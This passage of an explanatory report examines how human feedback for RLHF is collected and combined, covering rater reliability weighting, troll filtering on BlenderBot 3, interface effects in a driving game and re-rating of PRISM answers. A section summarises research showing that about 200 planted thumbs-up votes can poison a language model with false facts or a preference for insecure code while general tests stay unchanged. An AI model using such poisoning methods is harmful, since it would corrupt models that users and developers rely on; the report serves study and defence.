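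The researchers simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters). Most raters were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. It helped most when the raters' skill varied widely. In one crowd of 15 where the gap was about four points, simulated robots trained on the weighted labels learned to walk or run better than those trained on majority labels. In a crowd where the two methods were about equally accurate, the robots' results were closer.

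Reliability weighting works, but the gain over a plain vote is modest unless some raters are much worse than others. Chhan and colleagues' method also requires every rater to judge every pair. The Dawid–Skene loop needs only a few raters per pair, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product rarely provide even that, because each answer usually has one reader.

### One label or three

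A developer with a budget for 3,000 labels can collect three on each of 1,000 pairs, or one on each of 3,000. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested the value of the extra labels per pair for Meta's social chatbots. They took pairs of replies from user traffic and had three annotators judge each pair independently. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the labels including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. The table shows how often each model predicted the annotators' choice.

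| Training labels | Tested on single labels | Tested on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, with conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

One label per pair worked as well as three. A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so other annotators' labels on other pairs offset one annotator's mistake. Keeping only unanimous pairs gives cleaner labels but fewer of them, and here the two effects roughly cancelled. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave much the same result.

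The test set was different, because noisy test labels hide progress. Measured against single labels, training seemed to achieve almost nothing, but against unanimous labels it added about four points. If a test label is right 70% of the time, improving a model's true accuracy from 67% to 71% raises its score only from 56.8% to 58.4%. When the budget is limited, the extra votes are therefore better spent on the test set.

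Meta's annotators judged which reply was more engaging, which is largely a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

Training can also give split votes less weight instead of discarding them or treating them like unanimous ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, score raters of language-model answers with the Dawid–Skene loop, then reduce the influence of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. With five equally reliable raters and the method's scaling constant at 0.5, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98, a 4–1 vote 0.75 and a 3–2 vote 0.53. They report better results than standard training methods. But even an evenly split pair keeps half a vote's weight, so doubtful labels still have some influence.

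### Helpers and trolls

Careless raters' mistakes partly cancel out, but hostile raters may deliberately skew their feedback in the same direction. Meta had to deal with both after August 2022, when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that accompanied the launch, argued that learning from such users would require algorithms that could withstand adversarial behaviour. The chatbot is now obsolete, but the project remains a useful record of what the public sends in.

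Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down led to a short list of reasons. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed more than 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They estimated that about 30% of the users were trying to trick the bot or sending it toxic messages.

They then had paid raters judge samples of the bot's messages. The raters approved of 90% of the messages that users had liked, 83% of those with no reaction, and 46% of those that users had marked as inappropriate. Some of those flags may have been malicious, but people also disagree about what is inappropriate.

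A thumbs-up from a hostile user was weaker evidence of a good message than one from an ordinary user, but it was still informative. In hostile conversations, paid raters approved of 81% of the messages users had liked, against 77% of those without a reaction. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Throwing out everyone who swore at the bot would therefore have lost some honest feedback.

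Telling helpers from trolls is harder when only one person has rated each message, because there are no other ratings to compare. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used a classifier in place of the missing raters. They split the labels into several parts. For each part, they trained the classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. A single disagreement may be an honest difference of opinion or the classifier's mistake, but a user who disagrees repeatedly is suspicious.

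They tested this on messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The table gives the final classifier's error rate.

| Who gave the labels besides honest helpers | No filter | Suspect labels removed | Suspect users and labels removed | Perfect troll removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
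| Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Lazy users who often answer at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| "Gaslight trolls" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped most against trolls who were wrong in a consistent way, but added nothing against lazy users. Dropping suspect users without also checking individual labels left a 23% error rate with ordinary trolls, because it discarded those users' correct labels too. The filters also did slight harm when everyone was honest, because they discarded some helpers' labels.

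The gaslight trolls sent only subtly offensive messages and marked all of them safe, deliberately creating another case of shared bias. No filter improved on ordinary training, and most did worse. The training data had no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the classifier could not learn that the trolls were wrong.

The benefit was smaller on real BlenderBot 3 data, where Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message was good. Training on users' thumbs gave an accuracy of 80.7%, and removing suspect users raised it to 82.0%. Training on paid raters' labels gave 88.8%, although there were only about 23,000 of them, compared with 94,000 thumbs. Filtering therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between unfiltered thumbs and paid labels, though the comparison somewhat favours the paid raters because paid raters also labelled the test messages. Adding the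 filtered thumbs to the paid labels brought accuracy to 89.2%.

Meta used the combined data, along with separate safety data, to train a successor called BlenderBot 3x. Raters judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The troll filter can't be credited with most of that improvement. In experiments on a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped little, while using a reward model to label all the bot's messages helped much more.

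### Votes that plant false claims

An attacker with a specific aim needs far fewer votes than a troll who wants to spoil the training data in general. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access could plant a false claim in a language model that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They tested this on a small open model with simulated user feedback, not on a live product.

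About 200 planted votes among 2,000 made the model choose a made-up fact on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would not have noticed. Adding honest feedback did not help much, because the number of planted votes mattered more than their share. The model still learned false financial news when honest votes outnumbered planted ones by a hundred to one.

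The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Its answers about the made-up facts and the news usually reflected its earlier training, and even 5,000 planted votes among 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. A preference for insecure code carried over more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Another training method also reduced the effect. Commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers could not examine.

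Majority voting offers little protection against this, because honest users are unlikely to have rated the same obscure claim and outvoted the attacker. People also manipulate votes on public chatbot leaderboards, but to change a model's rank rather than its knowledge.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Every method so far treats persistent disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Sometimes the person who disagrees simply wants something else.

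Suppose eight raters prefer short answers and two prefer detailed ones, and everyone votes according to taste 90% of the time. The Dawid–Skene loop labels the short answers correct and scores the eight at about 90% and the two at about 10%. A score of 10% gives a weight of −2.2, so a vote from either of the two for a detailed answer counts as strong evidence for the short one. The more consistently they vote for detailed answers, the more strongly their votes count against those answers. If they had clicked at random, their votes would have had a weight near zero.

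In a simulation by Chhan and colleagues, eleven raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour, and the weights no longer separated them. A minority can therefore look like saboteurs in one batch of comparisons and be indistinguishable from the majority in another.

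Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference. They say this is meant as a statistical summary, not to force a single correct answer. But training still uses one winner per pair.

Whether a developer should mark down raters who disagree with the majority depends on why it asked for ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system behaves. Marking down dissenters makes sense when raters are applying a company's content policy or answering a question of fact. It doesn't make sense in a survey of community opinion, where dissent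 is part of the result, or in a vote, where the minority may lose but its votes shouldn't be recorded as errors.

Most developers' rating tasks mix these roles. A rater who prefers one medical answer to another may be judging accuracy, tone and length with a single click. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate questions and treating each according to its role. Developers could then weight raters by reliability on questions of accuracy but not on questions of taste, though the task would take longer and cost more.

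Another option is to compare raters with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring people on whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated later, reworded or with its options reordered. Disagreement between raters is probably noise if they also contradict themselves, but probably reflects a real difference in preference if they don't. The two raters who like detail would score well under this method. However, a troll who answers consistently, or anyone with a firmly held false belief, would get a perfect score, so the method can't replace a check on accuracy.

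The software can also sort raters into groups before combining their votes. In a larger simulation with 110 raters on one side and 40 on the other, Chhan and colleagues divided the raters by their weights and computed labels for each group separately. About 1% of the minority's labels were wrong, and all of the majority's were correct. This gives the developer two accurate reward models that disagree, and the researchers leave open how a robot should choose between them.

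## Changing the question and the display in a driving game

Scoring raters for reliability shows whose answers to trust, but an algorithm can still learn the wrong lesson from a reliable rater if it misinterprets their choice. Someone comparing two short clips of a vehicle may pick the clip in which it has earned more so far or the one in which it is better placed to succeed later, and the recorded label is the same either way.

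Researchers usually respond by looking for an assumption that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to give answers that fit the existing assumption. They randomly assigned people to different displays, lessons and questions in a driving game, then used their choices to learn a reward function, the rule that sets how many points each event in the game is worth.

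### Two ways to judge a clip

In the game, a delivery van drives across a grid to a destination. In a simplified version, the van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 point for each coin, which it can collect only once. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game. The van starts five moves from the goal, with no coins on the direct route, so the best possible total is 45.

In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, which leaves it eight moves from the goal. In clip B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal.

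Partial return is the reward collected within the clip. Regret is how far the clip falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best further total from where the clip ends)

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best further total from the end of the clip | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

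The Bradley–Terry model can use either partial return or regret as the score. If people judge by partial return, clip A leads by 2 points, and the model predicts they will choose it 88% of the time. If they judge by regret, clip B leads by 4 points, and the model predicts they will choose it 98% of the time.

Suppose a rater clicks B because the van is going the right way. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so the rewards within the clips differ only because of the two coins. An algorithm that assumes partial return can only treat the click as a mistake or as evidence that coins are bad. With enough clicks like this, it will learn to avoid coins.

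Partial return is the standard assumption, and Christiano and colleagues used it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as an alternative and compared the two on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the delivery game. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. People's choices lean towards regret without any instruction, but neither model predicts them well.

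Preferences based on partial return also can't distinguish some games when both clips have the same number of moves. Adding 2 points to every move raises both totals equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A game where each move loses 1 point therefore produces the same preferences as one where each move earns 1 point, even though the van should hurry to the goal in the original game and drive around forever in the altered one. To tell the two games apart, the researcher has to include pairs in which one clip ends sooner than the other, because more careful answers about clips of equal length won't help.

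### The displays, lessons and questions

The real game has a 10-by-10 grid. Brick roads deduct extra points for a move, and roadblocks deduct one point. Hitting a sheep deducts 50 points and ends the game. Coins stay in place, but at best they offset the points lost on a move. Participants learned these values by playing practice maps before rating any clips, so they all had the same goal. The researchers knew the correct reward function, but the learning algorithm had to infer it from the participants' choices.

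In the display experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return next to it, 43 saw its regret labeled as "opportunity cost", and 42 saw only the clips. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers. A real project couldn't copy this design, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the project is trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues meant the experiment as a proof of concept.

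The training experiment had 10 people in each of three conditions, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips. One group learned to work out partial return, which the lessons called the "score so far". Another learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips from the same starting point in the same order as regret. Both groups practised on other maps and got feedback. They also learned what to avoid. For example, the partial return group learned not to count points the van might score later when choosing a path. The control group got no such lessons.

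The final question also differed. The trained groups chose the path with the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the control group chose the path they preferred. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the lessons and a question that matches them. People without the lessons took about half as long. At the researchers' rate of $15 an hour, the lessons raised the cost of a label from about 7.5 cents to 15 cents.

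A follow-up with another 10 people per condition tested whether the lessons carried over to a new game. These people had the same lessons with the delivery van, then judged clips from a game in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the point values are different.

The question experiment dropped the lessons and changed only the wording of the question, with 9 people per condition and 50 pairs each. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret. They had chosen these wordings by voting among themselves.

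Another follow-up, with 10 people per condition, added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so a good decision can have a bad result, or the reverse. Suppose a van three moves from the goal enters a tunnel at no cost and is equally likely to come out one move or 13 moves away. Its best possible total was 47 before it entered and is 49 or 37 afterward, an average of 43. Entering was a bad decision, so regret is 4 (47 − 43) at either exit. A third statistic, the change in expected return, depends on the actual exit and is +2 at the lucky one and −10 at the unlucky one. To encourage people to judge paths this way, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

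### Conformity and the learned reward

The researchers measured conformity, which is how often people chose the clip with the better value of the target statistic, calculated from the game's true points. They also tested the learned reward. To do this, they fitted a reward function to the choices while assuming the target model, worked out the best way to play under that reward, and scored this play in the real game. On their scale, random play scores 0, perfect play scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. They repeated this test with smaller and larger portions of the data.

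| What changed | Target statistic | Conformity: control | Conformity: changed interface | Near-optimal play, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| Number on display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
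| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The control figures differ between experiments partly because people judged different sets of clips, so the useful comparisons are within a row. The display had the clearest effect, raising conformity by 20 to 27 points in the largest experiment, although people could ignore the numbers shown.

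The evidence from the smaller experiments is weaker than it looks. The significance tests treat each choice as an independent observation, but in the training experiment the roughly 500 choices per condition came from only 10 people, so one person with an unusual way of judging supplies a tenth of the data. For the learned reward, the researchers reshuffled the same answers ten times and compared the resulting curves by eye, which doesn't show what another 10 people would have done.

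The researchers also removed many people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. In the question experiment they removed 33 of 60. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The comprehension test came after the ratings, so the lessons may have affected who passed, making the remaining groups less comparable than random assignment would normally ensure. Because of the removals, the results describe people who understood the game, often only about half of a paid crowd.

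### Better conformity, worse play

Training people to use partial return made their choices match it 76% of the time instead of 54%. But the reward functions learned from these choices led to near-optimal play less often than those learned from the control group's choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the blind spot for a constant added to every move. They had picked pairs that would expose such a constant for the display experiment, but for the training experiment they mostly used random clips, to be more realistic. Only 72 of those 500 pairs had one clip that ended early. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the goal early, the partial return algorithm learned good rewards more often from every group's choices.

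The blind spot can't be the whole explanation, because the control group judged the same pairs and produced better rewards. The control group probably did better because untrained people partly judge by regret. When they pick the van that is heading for the goal, their choices contain information about where the goal is, even if the algorithm misinterprets it. The lessons taught people to leave this information out.

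Another result fits this explanation. The partial return algorithm often learned good rewards from people trained to judge by regret, although their choices broke its assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) had already shown why this can happen in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret, the algorithm learns to penalise each move by its regret. In the simplified game without coins, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, which covers the penalty for the step and for coming back. A van that collects the most reward still takes the best route, and the rewards guide it at every step. The method isn't safe in general, because if errors make the rewards around some circular route add up to more than 0, the van can collect more by never finishing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the same process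 explains their own result, but leave the test to future work.

So when people and the algorithm share an assumption, the match is only as useful as that assumption. In the conclusion of their 2026 revision, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results for partial return contradict this.

### What didn't carry over

In the spaceship game, the partial return lessons still worked, but the regret lessons had no effect on conformity. The researchers suspect mental fatigue. People in the regret group found it harder to stay focused and were less confident that they could work out the number. On a seven-point scale, they rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, against 1.2 in the partial return group, though 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The researchers also note that the control group already matched regret 73%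 of the time, which left less room for improvement. No intervention in any of the experiments raised conformity with regret above 76%.

The learned reward improved in the spaceship game anyway. If conformity didn't rise, it can't easily explain the improvement. The lessons may have changed the choices in a way that doesn't show up in the average, such as fewer mistakes on the most informative pairs, or the difference may be due to the particular 10 people in each group.

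Rewording the question to ask about "immediate outcomes" moved people about 10 points towards partial return. A version that asked about "better decision-making" had no measurable effect, perhaps because many people had already taken "Which path do you prefer?" to mean the same thing.

With tunnels, asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was meant to make them judge by the change in expected return, but it didn't do so significantly. It instead made their choices significantly more likely under the regret model, while the question written for regret had no significant effect. A designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide to how a question will affect people's choices. Testing the wording first on clips with known values would take little work, although a wording that works in one game may fail in another.

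### Fitting people to the algorithm

One objection to these interventions is that they fit people to a machine, when RLHF is supposed to do the reverse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their preferences, not what they want. On their account, a person has an underlying reward function, and the interface affects how the person translates it into a click.

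This is a good reply in the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same points. A trained rater who picks clip A because of its "score so far" is answering a different question from whether A shows good driving, and an algorithm designed for that question can use the answer. The researchers also considered whether the lessons had just taught people the game's points better. If so, the trained groups' choices should have fitted both the partial return and regret models better. Instead, people trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group did.

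But the trained raters didn't all accept the rule they were following. After the experiment, the regret group rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, and the partial return group rated theirs at 4.2. The partial return group had often recorded choices they thought were wrong. This didn't compromise their values, because the researchers had supplied the goal. In a project where nobody knows the correct reward, the same training could keep raters from recording objections that the developer needs to hear.

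The reply also requires raters to have a stable preference before they click. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often lack one on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In such cases, a new question may produce a new preference, and there is no earlier one for the interface to leave unchanged. This is a smaller worry when one option is clearly better, such as a van that avoids the sheep.

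The objection is also practical. If developers train raters to follow an assumption, the raters will no longer correct it, so developers need to choose the right one. Regret assumes perfect play after the clip ends, and real systems don't play perfectly. Suppose a short route past a sheep saves three moves. A perfect driver should take it and gain 3 points. But a van with a 10% chance of hitting the sheep, which would turn +50 into −50, loses about 10 points on average from that risk, so the longer route is better by about 7. A rater who has noticed that the van drives poorly might prefer the long route, but one trained to work out the "biggest possible final score" would choose the short one.

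Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people take a system's ability into account. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a second watched the car drift and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. The researchers removed inattentive participants, leaving 46 people per group, and averaged each person's answers before running their tests. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good drive. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

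In a separate simulation, the researchers tested whether labels should assume perfect control when the agent sometimes moves at random. When half its moves were random, labels that accounted for this gave an average score of −7.36, against −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. With 30% random moves, the gain was smaller, −3.70 against −4.07. But with 10% random moves, labels that wrongly assumed perfect control gave the better score, 3.11 against 1.47. Accurate beliefs about the system may help when it is unreliable, but they don't always lead to better labels.

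Dandekar and colleagues suggest a way to tell honest guidance from manipulation when a developer shows raters examples of a system's behaviour. The examples should represent what the system really does, and a developer who hides the system's failures is manipulating the labels. The numbers displayed in the delivery game would pass a similar test, because they were correct and people could see them. A reworded question is harder to judge, because it contains no false information but raters don't know that the developer chose the wording to push their answers in a particular direction.

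### From a delivery van to a chatbot

This study was possible because the researchers taught people the reward. They knew how many points every move was worth, so they could count how often people followed each rule and check whether the learned reward was right. Chatbot developers have no known reward to compare against. They could teach raters a rule or change the question, but they couldn't tell whether the resulting reward was closer to what people want.

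The game's terms also have exact meanings. Researchers can calculate which path has the higher "score so far", but "helpful" might mean informative to one chatbot rater and emotionally supportive to another. If a developer replaces "Which answer is more helpful?" with a different question, raters may start judging a different quality, so the developer can't be sure that only the way they express their preferences has changed.

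Chatbots also differ in structure. A clip of the van contains several moves, which partial return and regret can score differently, whereas chatbot training with human feedback has mostly treated each reply as a complete task with a single step. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that partial return and regret then lead to the same training algorithm, with the same code and scores, and differ only in how the scores are interpreted. If raters judge the immediate value of a reply, the algorithm is short-sighted because it ignores the rest of the conversation. If raters have already considered where the reply leads, ignoring later turns does no harm.

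The wording of the question could therefore matter more for chatbots, since the algorithm won't correct for short-sighted ratings. Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. One reply guesses what the user meant, and the other asks. A rater looking for "better immediate outcomes" might choose the guess, while one looking for "better decision-making" might choose the clarifying question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this, though they expect their approach to be most useful for language models that learn longer tasks.

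The finding most likely to carry over to chatbot rating is that changing a single sentence can change the labels, even when everything else stays the same. The people in the question experiment had learned the same points, judged the same pairs of clips and passed the same comprehension test, so different values can't easily explain why one group's choices matched partial return 65% of the time and the other's 55%. Chatbot raters do differ in their values, so it is harder to tell how much of a disagreement comes from the people and how much from the question.

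## Re-measuring the preferences in a public dataset

Chatbot answers have no known points, unlike the delivery game, but researchers can show people the same answers a second time. Any change in the judgments then comes from the raters, the interface or chance.

Re-measuring preferences requires a dataset that keeps the exact answers and records who judged them. PRISM, a public collection of chatbot ratings from late 2023, does both. Researchers have since reused its answers and scores and contacted some of its participants again.

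### What PRISM recorded

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific. They gave 68,371 scores in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The British and American groups roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but the sample as a whole leaned white, Western and educated.

Each person filled in a survey and then held six conversations, two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. They typed a message, up to four models answered, and they placed each answer on a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. Kirk and colleagues wanted people to apply their own standards, so they didn't define a good answer. They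 told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the scores.

They chose a slider over pairwise comparison partly because researchers can turn scores into a ranking but not the reverse. However, slider ratings are noisier than pairwise comparisons, and the scores are harder to compare between people.

From the second message on, people rated two answers from whichever model had scored highest on the first. These answers differed only because language models generate words partly at random. About 70% of the messages in PRISM come from these later turns, so many of its comparisons are between fairly similar answers.

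### Raters who know they are teaching an AI

PRISM's survey asked participants to imagine that they were instructing an AI system. People may answer differently when they see themselves as its teachers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. They changed their choices to teach the AI to be fair, even when they couldn't benefit from the training themselves. They kept to the new behaviour when they later played again and were told that their choices would no longer train an AI.

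The result held across five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. It doesn't show how much the same thing happens with chatbot ratings, where the rater gives up nothing by answering on principle. The change in behavior distorts the data for a developer who wants to predict how people behave, but may improve it for one who wants to know how people think an AI should behave.

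### Scores and rankings from the same person

Turning PRISM's scores into rankings assumes that people would have ranked the answers the same way if asked. Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise choices and found that the two often conflicted. The conflicts tended to involve answers that people saw as close in quality. Some arose because raters changed their standard. In one case, they gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two directly. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself about as often as people did, so human fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

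In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants in September 2025. Each person talked with four models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and scored them on a slider. The highest-scored conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. That is a good deal of agreement, but in nearly a third of trials the favourite depended on how the researchers asked, even though the same person was judging the same conversations in the same sitting.

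People's behavior matched their stated preferences even less well. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

### The same answers, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) reused PRISM's answers and slider to compare reading with listening. They took 100 messages from the open conversations, each with two answers, and had software read the answers aloud in a neutral voice. They recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned half to read the answers and half to listen. Everyone read the earlier conversation as text. The two answers came one after the other, in an order that varied between raters, and listeners had to hear each one in full before they could replay it. Twelve people failed an attention check, which left 94 raters and about nine scores per answer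 in each medium.

The researchers averaged the scores and compared the highest-scoring answers. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer for 53 of the 100 messages, about as often as expected by chance.

Readers and listeners disagreed most over a request for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. In another case, a model made a reasonable suggestion of something to watch, then added an invented dialogue. Readers, who could skip the dialogue, scored this answer about the same as the other one. Listeners, who had to hear it all, gave it 34 points and the other answer 75.

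The 53% agreement between readers and listeners doesn't by itself show that people want different things from speech and text. When the researchers split the readers into random halves for a subset of 30 messages, the two halves agreed on the winner only 54% of the time. Two groups of readers can therefore disagree almost as much as readers and listeners do. This comparison is rough, because each half had only four or five raters per answer and those 30 messages produced less agreement than most.

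The scores are better evidence. A statistical model fitted them significantly better when it let the effect of the medium vary from message to message, so hearing an answer does seem to change some judgments, though not in one general direction. The winner changed for 68% of messages that depended on the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained ones. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the medium may affect how much people care about coherence between turns. But the messages that depended on an earlier turn come from the part of PRISM where one model wrote both answers, so the two answers may simply have been more alike.

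Length mattered less to listeners than to readers. The same increase in length raised scores by 4.9 points in text and 3.5 in audio, perhaps because a listener can't see at a glance that an answer is long. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

In both media, people scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Text interfaces usually avoid this by showing two answers side by side, which isn't possible with speech. Varying the order cancels out the advantage across many raters, but it still affects each person's vote. A developer that has stored scores can subtract the average advantage afterwards, but can't make this correction if it has stored only votes for A or B.

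Listeners also expressed preferences at smaller score gaps than readers did. When readers said they preferred one answer, their scores for the two answers differed by 42 points on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. A developer who turns scores into labels and treats every gap below 30 points as a tie would discard many of the listeners' real preferences.

These results come from synthetic speech, raters in the United States, and harmless answers that language models had written to be read. In a follow-up with a more expressive voice, the gap between listeners' scores moved closer to the gap between readers' scores, so the flat delivery probably caused part of the difference between the two groups. Answers written for speech could also give different results.

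### From one rater to nine

Broukhim and colleagues also measured how reliable a single score is, using the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from raters' habits or chance. For one rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio, a difference that could be due to chance. For the average of about nine raters it was 0.74 in text and 0.81 in audio.

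The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two sets of figures. Suppose the variation in single scores adds up to 1. With a reliability *r* of 0.241, the answers account for 0.241 of it and everything else for 0.759. Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves the first part alone and divides the second by *k*, as long as the raters err independently. The reliability of the average is then:

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

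The text answers had 8.9 raters on average:

R = 8.9 × 0.241 / (1 + 7.9 × 0.241) = 2.145 / 2.904 = 0.74

The gains shrink quickly. Three raters give 0.49 and nine give 0.74, but eighteen give only 0.85, and it takes 29 to reach 0.90.

Reliability can be high even when the raters are wrong. If every rater adds ten points to a flattering answer, the answers' scores differ more from one another and reliability goes up.

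The figures also describe scores for single answers, but a training label depends on the gap between two answers to the same message. Some messages get good answers from any model, which makes the scores look reliable but doesn't help to pick a winner. A randomly chosen reader picked the same winner as the full panel on 61% of messages, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Nine raters per answer would make most training data unaffordable, but Meta's experiment with its social chatbots suggested that extra votes matter more in a test set than in training. Broukhim and colleagues propose having a language model score the answers first. A single human rating matched the panel's winner on 76% to 78% of messages where the model's scores for the two answers were far apart, but on only 49% to 52% where they were close. A developer could therefore assign two raters to messages with a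 wide gap in scores and three to the others.

### Four kinds of response

More raters help only if each has a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check this before deciding how to combine votes. They borrow from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

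The researchers sort responses into four kinds, each with its own test.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands an answer | Ask the same question again later |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
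| Measurement artefact | A misread answer, a misunderstood task or a habit of picking by position | Show the same options in a different order |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may be weak | Check that it passes the other tests and fits the rater's answers to related questions |

The tests don't fully separate the kinds. Someone who builds a new judgment each time will also fail the first test, so the researchers also look at the content. They call an unstable score a non-attitude if the answer contains nothing to have a view about, and a constructed preference if there are good reasons on both sides. A rater who always understands "helpful" differently from the developer passes every test, so finding this difference takes interviews or comparisons between groups of raters.

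Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the first test, repeating 5% of the questions in a 10,000-label project, would add only $250 to a $5,000 bill at 50 cents a label. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat so that people don't just remember their first answer.

### One greeting, three scores

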